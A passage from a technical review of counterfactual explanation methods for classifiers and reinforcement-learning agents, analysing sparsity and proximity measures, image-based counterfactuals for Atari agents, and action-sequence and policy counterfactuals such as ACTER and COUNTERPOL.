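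The special layer seems to matter more than the L0 term in the loss. Without the L0 and smoothness terms, SPARCE changed only 32% of values in the ball-catching data. It changed 33% with the L0 term alone and 27% with both terms, but these differences are within the variation between runs. This fits the earlier point that L0 gives gradient descent no direction.

### How failures distort sparsity scores

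Researchers often average sparsity over valid counterfactuals only, since an invalid one explains nothing. Samoilescu and colleagues point out that this favours methods that fail on hard cases. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, they compared their own method with LORE, which derives counterfactuals from a simple local model of the classifier. LORE had a lower L0 (0.09 against 0.11) and a lower L1 (0.11 against 0.19), but only 18% of its counterfactuals were valid, against 99% for their method.

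Comparing methods only on the cases that both solved doesn't remove the bias. Suppose five of ten cases are easy and need one changed feature, and the other five are hard and need three. Method A solves all ten, but changes two features instead of one in two of the easy cases. Method B never changes more than one feature, so it fails on every hard case. On the five easy cases, A changes 1.4 features on average and B changes one, so B looks better even though it solves only half of the cases.

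| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 10 | 5 |
| Average features changed, all valid answers | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Average features changed, shared successes | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Questions answered with at most 1 change | 3 | 5 |
| Questions answered with at most 2 changes | 5 | 5 |
| Questions answered with at most 3 changes | 10 | 5 |

B changes fewer features on both averages, but the shared successes favour B because they are exactly the questions that a single change can answer, and B tries only single changes. The last three rows are fairer because they count every failure against the method. In those rows, B is better for a user who accepts only one change, and A is better for a user who accepts three.

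### Building a counterfactual one feature at a time

Instead of removing changes after a search, CounterFlowNet adds them one at a time. Furman and colleagues train a network on a classifier's predictions to edit data records in these steps:

1. Start from the original record.
2. Choose a feature that hasn't changed yet.
3. Choose a new value for it.
4. Stop, or return to step 2 unless the record has reached a set limit on changes.

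A mask removes forbidden choices, such as changing someone's race or lowering their age. Users can alter the mask without retraining the network. But ruling out changes to some features can lead to more changes in others. On the Adult dataset, the share of numerical features that changed rose from 41% to 50% under the strictest set of rules.

The network learns to produce each counterfactual with a probability proportional to its reward, the product of scores for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity. Before weighting, the sparsity score is 1 for one changed feature, 0.37 for two and 0.14 for three. Counterfactuals that are nearly valid receive part of the validity score, which guides training, and the method discards invalid results at the end.

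The logarithm of this reward is a weighted sum, so the weights still matter. But because the network samples, it can return options that a search for the single best score would never select. If it drew the earlier candidates A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^(−score), it would draw B about 16% of the time at μ = 1.5. It would draw B less often if the reward favoured low scores more strongly.

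Furman and colleagues report the share of changed features separately for numbers and labels. Multiplying these shares by the number of features gives the average total per counterfactual:

| Dataset | Features | DiCE | CounterFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Credit default | 23 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Lending Club | 12 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

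CounterFlowNet changed fewer features on four of the five datasets, but it averaged more than two changes on every dataset. These averages cover only valid counterfactuals, which matters little here because at least 94% were valid for either method. In a separate test on German credit data, a random-search version of DiCE changed about 2.4 of 20 features and CounterFlowNet about 6.2. In that test, CounterFlowNet's counterfactuals differed more from one another, and its weight on sparsity was very low.

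Furman and colleagues tested only classifiers, but much of the method could work for an agent. It needs only the model's outputs, so the probability of the desired action could replace that of the desired class. The mask could enforce simple rules, such as a station's capacity limit. The network could train on recordings of the agent.

Its plausibility score would be harder to carry over because it compares a candidate with the density of nearby training examples, so it could reject a possible state that the agent rarely visits. The edits also aren't moves in the environment, so a counterfactual with one changed feature could be many steps away or unreachable. Replacing the edits with the agent's own actions would solve this, but one action can change many features, so the method would lose direct control over sparsity. A compromise would be to set one feature at a time and let the simulator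 update whatever depends on it, provided the simulator can start from an edited state.

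## What counts as a small change when the agent sees images?

An agent that plays a video game usually receives pixels instead of a list of features. A search could treat every pixel as a feature, but the usual distances then poorly measure how different two frames look. Suppose a greyscale frame has 80 × 80 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a ghost in it covers 6 × 6 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5.

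| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost moves 1 pixel | 12 | 6.0 | 1.73 |
| Ghost moves 6 pixels | 72 | 36.0 | 4.24 |
| Ghost moves 60 pixels | 72 | 36.0 | 4.24 |
| Every pixel changes by 1/255 | 6,400 | 25.1 | 0.31 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, so nobody would notice it. By L1 and L2, this noise is a smaller change than moving the ghost by its own width. By L0 and L1, the single white pixel is the smallest change. Pixel distance stops growing once the ghost's old and new positions no longer overlap, so moving it 60 pixels gives the same distance as moving it 6.

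### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Faint noise can change an agent's output because the effects of many tiny changes add up. For the controller 3a + 2b + c, changing each feature by 1/255 moves the output by at most 6/255, or about 0.02. For a linear controller with 6,400 pixels as inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, noise of the same size that matched the signs of the weights would move the output by about 2.5. An input altered slightly to make a model go wrong is called an *adversarial example*.

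The search for one can be identical to the search for a counterfactual:

minimise d(s, s') subject to π(s') = a'

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but saw two differences in practice. Work on adversarial examples mostly used distance measures that favour small changes to many inputs, and the resulting images were not "possible worlds", because no camera would produce them.

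In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both points. Earlier experiments had shown that changing a single pixel could often fool an image classifier. Such a change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. Other researchers had printed adversarial images and found that photographs of them still fooled classifiers, so these images can occur in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. People learn something from "if your income had been £45,000" because they know what an income is, but they learn nothing from the redness of one pixel.

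Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two also differ by definition. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier were never wrong, no image could fool it, but one could still find a counterfactual for an image of a 3, namely the closest image that it labels 9. He adds that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input, while a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different output, because a more distant one may include changes that made no difference. If an explanation changed an applicant's gender as well as her income, she might blame the decision on her gender even if it had no effect.

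He also doubts that the dividing line can be whether the inputs are meaningful, because adversarial examples exist for meaningful features too. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

Freiesleben's definition is hard to apply to agents because it requires a correct answer for each input. A game frame has no correct action in this sense, and two actions may be equally good. One substitute test is whether the situation in the game has changed. If the only change is faint noise, the best action stays the same, so switching to a much worse action is an error. If a ghost has moved, the new action may well be right.

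Under Freiesleben's definition, if the closest frame that changes the action differs only by noise, it is a counterfactual and possibly also an adversarial example. Browne and Swift's point about meaning is therefore more useful to someone who wants to understand the agent. A developer might still want to see the noisy frame because it shows that the policy is fragile. One theory that Freiesleben reviews is that models rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice, so the frame may even be a faithful explanation.

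*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) notes that standard gradient searches on images tend to produce adversarial examples. Its method instead searches a *latent space*, a compressed representation in which each image is a list of numbers.

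### Searching in a latent space

Olson and colleagues had already applied this idea to agents that play Atari games. When they searched over pixels with an existing method for classifiers, the frames came out either unchanged or full of "snow". Their own method, described in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, uses the structure of the agent's network. The first part turns the last four frames into 256 numbers, and the second part turns those numbers into a probability for each action, so anything in the frames that affects the action has to pass through the 256 numbers.

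The method has six steps:

1. *Record the agent.* It plays for 25 million steps, with some random actions for variety.
2. *Remove information about the action.* An encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from them, and the encoder learns to make this impossible.
3. *Learn to redraw the frame.* A generator receives the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, and learns to reproduce the frame. It has to use the probabilities because the 16 numbers contain little information about the action.
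4. *Compress the agent's 256 numbers.* A Wasserstein autoencoder turns them into 128 numbers and back. Ordinary latent spaces have "holes", regions that correspond to no realistic frame, and this type of network is meant to avoid them.
5. *Search.* Starting from the 128 numbers for the current frame, gradient descent looks for a nearby point where the target action is more probable.
6. *Draw the counterfactual.* The generator receives the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities, and draws a frame.

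In one result for *Q\*bert*, where a character hops between coloured cubes, the agent would have moved up and left if the cube to its upper right had already been yellow. In a less successful result for *Seaquest*, the generator drew two submarines, although the game has only one.

Small objects are a particular problem because a generator can achieve a low average error by drawing the background well and leaving out a bullet. Olson and colleagues therefore ignore errors of up to about two colour levels per pixel, so that the background no longer dominates training. Bullets still disappear occasionally, which matters in a game where a single bullet can change which action is best.

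The search passes only the action probabilities to the generator, so two latent points with the same probabilities would give the same picture, however far apart they are. In one test, Olson and colleagues skipped the search. They set the target action's probability just above that of the original action, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and generated the frame. The picture was as good as with the full method and showed a small but meaningful change. They prefer the search because probabilities set by hand may not be ones the agent would ever produce. But the test suggests that the search contributes less to the picture than the design implies.

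The search also never tests the agent on the finished image. It checks the action at the latent point, but the agent may choose a different action when given the frame generated from that point.

### An objective without a weight

The problem that Olson and colleagues start from is a constrained one, to find the closest latent point at which the agent prefers the target action. To make it easier to solve, they replace the constraint with a second term and minimise

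‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a'|z))

where z₀ is the latent point for the original frame and π(a'|z) is the probability of the target action at z. The logarithm falls without limit as this probability approaches 1:

| Probability of target action | log(1 − probability) |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 |
| 50% | −0.7 |
| 90% | −2.3 |
| 99% | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | −6.9 |

An increase from 10% to 50% may be enough to change the action, but it improves the objective by only 0.6, while an increase from 99% to 99.9% improves it by 2.3 and changes nothing a user would care about.

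The distance term can't always prevent large moves in the latent space that raise the probability. The encoder scales its latent points to length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4. Raising the probability from 98% to 99.99% improves the objective by 5.3, which would outweigh even a move to the opposite side of the space.

How far the search goes depends on how quickly the target action's probability rises. Suppose there are only two actions, the target action starts at 12%, and its log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other action's) rise steadily with distance. In a state where they rise by 4 per unit, the agent switches to the target action at a distance of 0.5, but the objective is lowest much farther away, at about 2.0, where the probability is 99.7%. In a state where they rise by only 2 per unit, the agent switches at a distance of 1, but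 the objective is lowest at 0.16, where the probability is 16% and the agent still takes its original action.

The formula has no weights on its terms. Adding a weight to one term would help with one of these errors at a time. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, uses the same unweighted objective. The 2021 paper also gives no rule for when to stop gradient descent. Stopping as soon as the target action becomes the most probable would prevent most of the overshooting, as would capping the reward for changing the output.

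During training, a weight called λ controls how strongly the encoder removes information about the action. With a low λ, the generator relies less on the action probabilities, so changing them barely alters the picture. With a very high λ, the pictures become distorted. The 2019 version of the paper used 20, and the 2021 version used 50 for most agents and 100 for an agent with a deliberate flaw, to make the changes easier to see. The size of the visible change therefore depends partly on λ, so a difference in size between the flawed agent's counterfactuals and another agent's isn't evidence that the agents differ.

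Olson and colleagues found that the counterfactual closest in latent space often looked identical or nearly identical to the original frame. So for the frames they showed to people, they chose the target action that required the largest latent change.

### Turning frames for one action into frames for another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler design based on image translation, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups recorded frames by the action the agent chose, so all the "go left" frames form one *domain* and all the "go right" frames another. A network called StarGAN then learns to translate frames between domains. StarGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

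The generator G receives a frame s and a target action a', and learns from three losses:

- *Adversarial loss* is low when the discriminator can't tell the new frame from a real one.
- *Classification loss* is low when the discriminator assigns the new frame to the target action. The discriminator learns to do this from the recorded frames.
- *Reconstruction loss* is low when translating the new frame back to the original action a restores the original frame.

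The total loss is the adversarial loss plus the classification loss plus 10 times the reconstruction loss. After training, one pass through the network produces a counterfactual. The method needs only recordings of the agent's frames and actions, while Olson and colleagues' method needs access to the inside of the agent's network.

The classification loss uses the discriminator's prediction of the action, not the agent's choice. As with the student network in PDCF, the discriminator may predict the desired action for a counterfactual when the agent would choose a different one.

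The reconstruction loss is the part that is supposed to keep changes small. Its formula is

‖s − G(G(s, a'), a)‖₁

The reconstruction loss compares the original frame with the frame produced by translating it to the new action and back. No term in the loss measures the distance between the original and the counterfactual, ‖s − G(s, a')‖₁. Suppose a maze is symmetrical and the agent plays both sides alike. To turn "left" into "right", a generator could mirror the whole frame. The result would look real and make the agent choose "right", and mirroring it again would restore the original exactly. All three losses would be as low as possible, even though the player and every ghost had moved.

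This loss discourages changes that the network can't undo, and a network of this type learns local edits more easily than mirroring. But the loss doesn't force the network to change only relevant features, although Huber and colleagues write that it does. If the generator removes a ghost, it must later put it back in the same place, so it may learn to leave a trace of the ghost's position in the picture, perhaps one too faint for a person to see. Adding the direct distance to the loss, as Lang and colleagues do for recordings, would penalise large changes such as mirroring.

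### How the two methods compared

Huber and colleagues, who include Olson, tested both methods on three agents for *Pac-Man* and two for *Space Invaders*. One *Pac-Man* agent was rewarded for eating ghosts that had turned blue, another for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. One *Space Invaders* agent was normal and the other couldn't see its own ship.

They report the share of valid counterfactuals, along with proximity and sparsity. Proximity here is 1 minus the average change per colour value, as a fraction of the full range. Sparsity is the share of colour values that stay the same, so higher is better for all three. Each cell gives GANterfactual-RL first and the method of Olson and colleagues second:

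| Agent | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man*, blue ghosts | 59% / 28% | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.73 / 0.33 | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| *Pac-Man*, power pills | 49% / 20% | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| *Pac-Man*, staying alive | 46% / 20% | 0.995 / 0.992 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| *Space Invaders*, normal | 70% / 18% | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.011 / 6.180 |
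| *Space Invaders*, flawed | 53% / 17% | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.011 / 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL did better than the older method on every measure, most importantly validity. The *Pac-Man* agents had five actions and the *Space Invaders* agents six, so choosing at random would hit the target 20% or 17% of the time. Four of the older method's five validity scores are close to that. Huber and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because its action-related losses apply to the latent space rather than the final pixels. The newer method still failed in 30% to 54% of cases.

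Some of these failures may come from how the counterfactuals were tested. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, which lets them detect movement, but the generators produce only one. Huber and colleagues repeated that frame four times, so the agent saw a game in which nothing moved. It might have reacted differently if the preceding frames had shown realistic motion. One could check this by repeating the *original* frame four times and measuring how often the agent keeps its original action.

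The proximity scores all look excellent because most of a frame is background. In the 80 × 80 example, deleting the ghost would still give a proximity of 0.997, and so would deleting the player's character if it were the same size. Saulières shows an actual counterfactual for *Ms. Pac-Man* in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

The sparsity scores have the opposite weakness because, like the counts for CounteRGAN, they include every change, however faint. For the blue-ghost agent, GANterfactual-RL changed 27% of the values, but the average change over the whole frame was only 0.3% of the range. The values that changed therefore moved by about 1.1% of the range on average, or roughly 3 of 255 levels. Most of these changes were probably small errors in redrawing the frame, not changes to the game. Ignoring changes of only a few levels would give a more useful count.

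The quality of the recordings also mattered. Before training, Huber and colleagues removed frames with random actions, deleted duplicates and balanced the number of frames per action. Without these steps, validity for the blue-ghost agent fell from 59% to 45% and sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50.

For the normal *Space Invaders* agent, the older method took 6.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.7. A search with a fixed number of steps would take about the same time for every frame, so the missing stopping rule probably ends the search at a point that depends on the frame.

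### Counting pixels, latent changes or objects

To a viewer, the natural unit of change in a game is an object. A ghost that moves, a bullet that disappears and a cube that changes colour each count as one change, whatever their size in pixels. The three ways of measuring change can disagree completely:

| Change to the frame | Pixel distance | Distance in the agent's latent space | Objects changed |
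|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise that changes the action | Small | Large enough to change the action | 0 |
| A ghost moves and the action changes | Moderate | Large enough to change the action | 1 |
| The ship moves, but the agent can't see it | Moderate | Zero | 1 |

Latent distance, unlike pixel distance, reflects how the agent responds, but changes to objects the agent ignores don't affect it. Olson and colleagues encountered this problem with a simpler baseline, which searched 25 million recorded frames for the one closest in the agent's latent space. For the agent that couldn't see its ship, the result often showed the ship somewhere else. A viewer could easily conclude that the ship's position mattered to the agent, though it didn't. Their main method kept the ship in place because the generator also received the 16 numbers that describe the rest of the frame. In user studies, this method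 and GANterfactual-RL both helped people understand agents in some respects.

Each agent also has its own latent space, so a distance of 0.5 for one agent can't be compared with 0.5 for another. To get a common scale, a designer can count the objects that move, appear, disappear or change colour, and separately measure how far each one moves. PDCF comes close to this by searching over the positions and speeds of vehicles.

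*OCTET* (2023) does something similar for classifiers of driving scenes. It encodes an image into a latent space organised by object, and lets the user decide whether the search may move objects, change their appearance or both. For instance, a user could ask where another car would have to be for the decision to change, without the search changing how the road looks.

However, an object-level search can only find changes to listed objects. It will miss an agent's reaction to an unlisted score display or background texture, as well as adversarial noise, which changes no objects. This makes object-level distance better for explaining ordinary decisions and pixel distance better for testing how fragile a policy is. When the generator redraws the whole frame, as in both Atari methods, it makes sense to report both the number of changed objects and the share of pixels that changed by more than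 a few levels. A high pixel share with no changed objects may mean the counterfactual is adversarial.

Both Atari methods rely on generative networks that are several years old. Newer methods for image classifiers often use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step and usually produce more realistic pictures. Work on agents has moved more slowly. Saulières's survey lists only five methods that produce counterfactual states, three of them based on GANs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers had so far applied counterfactuals for RL only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

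Other methods change the goal of the search. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trains one network both to reconstruct the agent's observations and to predict outcomes of its behaviour. The search then moves through the network's latent space until a chosen outcome changes significantly, so the output change need not be a different action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a learned model of the environment to show how the world would have to change for the agent to act as the user expected. A better image generator could make either method's pictures more convincing, but the designer would still have to decide whether a small change means few pixels, a short latent distance or few objects.

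## How does the trade-off work for action sequences and whole policies?

After a self-driving car crashes, a passenger may want to know what the car could have done to avoid the crash. A counterfactual that answers this question changes the agent's actions, or its whole policy, instead of the state it observed. The output is the result of those actions, such as a return, a reward or whether a failure occurred. Proximity becomes the distance between two action sequences or two policies, and sparsity becomes the number of actions that differ.

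The simulator computes the states that follow from the new actions, so the counterfactual is always reachable, as with RACCER. In an example from Gajcin and Dusparic, this rules out avoiding a crash by moving to the left lane, because another vehicle was blocking the way.

### One large change or five small ones

Suppose a car brakes at 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 m/s² over five seconds and still hits the car ahead. To avoid the crash, it had to be 9 metres further back at the end. Extra braking of x during one second saves x/2 metres in that second and x metres in each later one. It therefore saves 4.5x metres in the first second, 2.5x in the third and 0.5x in the last. Each of these changes saves exactly 9 metres:

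| Extra braking | L0 | L1 | L2 | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 m/s² in every second | 5 | 3.6 | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| 3.6 m/s² in the third second | 1 | 3.6 | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 m/s² in the first second | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last column shows relative distance, which is the sum of the changes after dividing each by the original braking in that second. The five small changes have the lowest L2 distance, and the early change has the lowest L1 distance. The change in the third second has the lowest relative distance, because adding 3.6 to 4 is a smaller proportional change than adding 2 to 1. The two single changes have the same L0 distance. L0 arguably penalises the five small changes too much, since "brake slightly harder throughout" is as easy to understand as an instruction about one second.

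For discrete actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, only L0 is meaningful.

### Finding better insulin doses

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, use the relative distance. For original actions aᵢ and alternative actions a'ᵢ, it is

D = Σ |aᵢ − a'ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

The small positive number δ prevents division by zero. Its value matters when the original action is zero. If a patient received no insulin at some step, raising the dose to 0.03 units counts as a change of 3 with δ = 0.01 and 30 with δ = 0.001. Raising a dose from 0.30 to 0.33 units counts as a change of about 0.1 with either δ.

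The goal is to find the closest sequence from the same starting state that earns a higher return G:

minimise D subject to G(new) > G(original)

Any improvement is enough, however small. To solve the problem with RL, Dong and colleagues replace the constraint with a weighted sum:

maximise G(new) − λD

Here λ is the weight on distance, so raising it keeps the new actions closer to the original ones. (In the loss of Wachter and colleagues, raising λ has the opposite effect.)

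An alternative with a higher return can still have a lower weighted sum than the original actions. In the paper's example, an hour of insulin doses had a return of 12.8, and the best alternative shown had a return of 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. With λ = 1, the value used in the diabetes experiments, this alternative scores 13.7 − 1.13 = 12.57, while leaving the doses unchanged scores 12.8. The alternative scores higher only if λ is below about 0.8.

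Users can also require the agent to follow a given policy in some states. For example, a doctor might prescribe 0.03 units per step whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. Dong and colleagues handle this by removing those states from the learning problem. When the simulator enters one of them, the given policy acts until the simulator leaves them, and then the learning agent takes over. The same algorithm can therefore solve the problem with or without this requirement.

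That algorithm adapts TD3, an RL method for continuous actions:

1. Choose a recorded trajectory and return the simulator to its first state.
2. Run the new policy for the same number of steps, adding some noise to its actions so that it explores.
3. Subtract λD from the final reward.
4. Use the stored steps to train two networks that estimate action values. When computing training targets, take the lower of their two estimates, which guards against overestimation.
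5. Update the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, but less often than the value networks.

A single policy then produces counterfactuals for many trajectories, so a new question doesn't need a new search. However, the policy's only input is the current state, which doesn't identify the recorded actions it should stay close to. If two patients had similar glucose levels but received different doses, the policy has to output a compromise between the two doses.

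The algorithm also applies the distance penalty only at the end. Dong acknowledges in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) that such sparse feedback may limit training. But the distance D is a sum over steps, so the algorithm could subtract each step's contribution immediately without changing the undiscounted total.

### How often it found an improvement

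Dong and colleagues tested the method in a type 1 diabetes simulator and in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft controls its main and side engines to land on a pad. Each trajectory had 20 steps, which is one hour in the diabetes simulator. The test sets contained 18 trajectories from the diabetes simulator and 12 from Lunar Lander. The method had ten attempts at each trajectory and succeeded if at least one attempt earned a higher return than the recorded trajectory.

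Two versions had constraints that applied when glucose was below 100 mg/dL or the lander's sideways velocity was between −0.18 and 0.18. In these states, one version followed the original policy and the other took a fixed action (0.03 units of insulin or zero throttle). The baseline ran the original policy again.

| Version | Diabetes, one patient | Diabetes, several patients | Lander, one gravity | Lander, three gravities |
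|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53% | 44% | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy in constrained states | 47% | 40% | 65% | 54% |
| Fixed action in constrained states | 53% | 48% | 31% | 42% |
| Baseline | 44% | 39% | 61% | 50% |

A higher return is weak evidence of a better decision, because the baseline, which runs the same policy again, beat the recording in 39% to 61% of cases. This may be due to chance or to exploratory actions in the recordings. In the diabetes test with one patient, the new policy's lead over the baseline is fewer than two of the 18 trajectories. Its lead is larger in Lunar Lander, but the version with zero throttle did much worse than the baseline there, probably because it couldn't fire the engines in many states where the lander needed them.

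A second measure is the share of cases in which the new policy gained more return per unit of distance than the baseline did. Without constraints, this share was 67% and 86% for diabetes, and 38% and 94% for Lunar Lander. In the gravity setting with the 38% result, the method therefore found improvements more often than the baseline but usually gained less return per unit of distance.

Neither measure covers sparsity, and a new network probably changes nearly all 20 actions at least slightly. An earlier method by Tsirtsis, De and Rodriguez (2021), which inspired the approach, allows at most k actions to differ but works only with discrete actions.

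### Preventing a failure

Instead of a higher return, ACTER looks for a change that would have prevented a particular failure. The user defines the failure, such as a crash, and ACTER searches for alternatives to the last k actions before it. Gajcin and Dusparic define five properties:

- *Validity*: the new sequence avoids the failure when all random events, such as the weather, happen as they did before.
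- *Proximity*: the share of actions that changed if actions are discrete, or the average absolute change if they are continuous.
- *Sparsity*: the number of changed actions.
- *Stochastic uncertainty*: the probability that the sequence avoids the failure under other random events. Despite the name, higher is better.
- *Recency*: a penalty that is meant to be larger for changes further back in time, because people tend to imagine changing recent events.

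With k = 5, changing the last action should add 1/15 to the recency penalty and changing the first should add 5/15. (The printed formula charges every change equally, but the reported scores differ even between methods that change only one action, so the position was probably included in the calculation.)

Recency can conflict strongly with proximity. In the braking example, waiting until the last second would require 18 m/s² of extra braking, more than an ordinary car can manage.

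For discrete actions, proximity is sparsity divided by k, so the two can never conflict. The car in the highway test had five discrete actions, so ACTER was trading off three different aims, although the paper lists four.

ACTER uses the genetic algorithm NSGA-II and starts from altered copies of the failed sequence. In the highway task, it searched over the last five steps before the crash, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. With a population of 50 and five generations, it tested at most about 300 of them. A fast simulator could test all 3,125, which would show whether the 11% of crashes ACTER couldn't prevent were unavoidable.

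The second test used a simulated farm, where the agent waters and harvests a tomato plant and the failure is the plant's death. Gajcin and Dusparic compared ACTER with five simpler methods, which pick one important action and try random replacements. The table shows the simpler method that prevented the most failures in each environment:

| Measure | Highway: simpler method | Highway: ACTER | Farm: simpler method | Farm: ACTER |
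|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures prevented | 53% | 89% | 92% | 100% |
| Share of actions changed | 20% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| Success under other random events | 75% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

On the highway, ACTER changed an average of 1.5 actions out of five, while the simpler methods always changed one. Part of this difference comes from the bias described earlier, because ACTER's average includes crashes that no single change could prevent. The average also includes several alternatives per crash, some of which change more actions to make avoiding the crash more certain.

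The farm result is harder to justify. Gajcin and Dusparic note that an earlier harvest would often have saved the plant, yet ACTER changed about four of the ten actions. Undoing unnecessary changes, as Growing Spheres does with features, would probably make these explanations much shorter. Gajcin and Dusparic also report that ACTER was the most robust method in both environments, but every method's printed farm score for success under other random events is zero, so only the highway result supports this claim.

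In a user study, people found ACTER's sequences more useful than explanations that only named the action to change, but the sequences did not help them correct failures any better.

### Explaining a learned reward function

Some agents learn from a reward function learned from people's demonstrations or judgements, and that function may not reflect what people want. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, explains such a function by comparing two short trajectories from the same state. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets a reward of 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, which suggests that the function penalises swerving.

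They choose these pairs by six criteria:

1. *Validity* is the absolute gap between the average rewards of the two trajectories. It is a measure of output change, not a yes-or-no test.
2. *Proximity* matches each state and action with the closest one in the other trajectory, and compares positions, actions and objects.
3. *Diversity* favours pairs that differ from those already shown, for example in length or starting time.
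4. *State importance* favours starting states in which the policy strongly prefers some actions.
5. *Realisticness* is the counterfactual's reward minus the original's, on the reasoning that a trained agent is more likely to produce trajectories with high rewards.
6. *Sparsity* favours a low total length of the two trajectories, however many actions differ.

Validity and realisticness align when the counterfactual receives more reward than the original and conflict when it receives less. A strong weight on realisticness therefore steers the search away from examples of what the reward function penalises, which may be the examples a user most wants to see.

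Wehner and colleagues scale each criterion to between 0 and 1 and combine them in a weighted sum. To choose the weights, they drew 30 random sets, generated 1,000 explanations with each, and measured how much a neural network could learn from them. The network stood in for a human user. They trained it on pairs of trajectories from a grid world, where an agent rescues people from a burning building, and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories.

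| Criterion | Link between its weight and what the network learned | Weight in the best set |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Strongest | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Moderate | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Moderate | 0.58 |
| State importance | Moderate | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | Moderate | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | None or slightly negative | 0.85 |

The two columns differ on sparsity. Wehner and colleagues suggest that its high weight in the best set may be a fluke, which is plausible with only 30 sets for six weights. Another possible reason is that validity already favours short trajectories. If two trajectories differ by 4 points of reward in a single step, the gap in average reward is 4 when they last one step but 0.4 when they last ten.

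The search method also mattered. A tree search over action sequences produced the most informative explanations and took about 15 seconds each. A simpler method, which makes three deviations and then follows the policy, took about five seconds. The network learned much less from random trajectories than from either method. Even with the tree search, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was no higher than about 0.6. The low value of sparsity may be specific to a network, which can compare dozens of features at once. The researchers point out that people can't, and they didn't test the explanations on people.

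### Changing the whole policy

COUNTERPOL, a method by Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, alters the policy instead of one sequence. Starting from the original policy π₀, it looks for a similar policy π whose expected return J(π) reaches a target, which can be higher or lower than the original return. It minimises

|J(π) − R_target| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In one state it is

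Σ π₀(a|s) · log(π₀(a|s) / π(a|s)), summed over all actions a

and COUNTERPOL averages it over the states that the agent visits.

Like L2, KL divergence penalises one large change more than many small ones that add up to the same total. Suppose an agent visits five states equally often and chooses left or right with probability 50% in each. Raising the probability of left to 90% in one state gives an average KL divergence of 0.102. Raising it to 58% in all five states moves the same total probability but gives only 0.013. A search with this penalty will therefore tend to adjust the policy slightly in many states, which is hard to summarise for a user.

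The penalty can also stop the policy from reaching a distant target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace π₀ with the current policy after every few updates (ten in most of their tests). The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not its total distance from the original, so even if the final policy reaches the target, it may not be the closest one that does.

They tested COUNTERPOL on three simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the return is the number of steps for which a cart keeps a pole upright, a policy that started with a return of 236 reached 49, 245 and 451 for targets of 50, 250 and 450. The main results give the final returns and the number of updates, but not the final distance from π₀. Nearer targets didn't always need fewer updates, although the paper says they did. From a return of 368, COUNTERPOL needed about 1,340 updates to reach 250 and only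 108 to reach 50. The weight k had to vary from 1 to 100,000 between environments, so its values can't be compared across tasks.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the target is the highest possible return, their objective matches that of trust-region methods, a common family of RL algorithms that limit how far each update moves the policy. A counterfactual policy that performs better is then the same agent after more training, and the target only determines when training stops.

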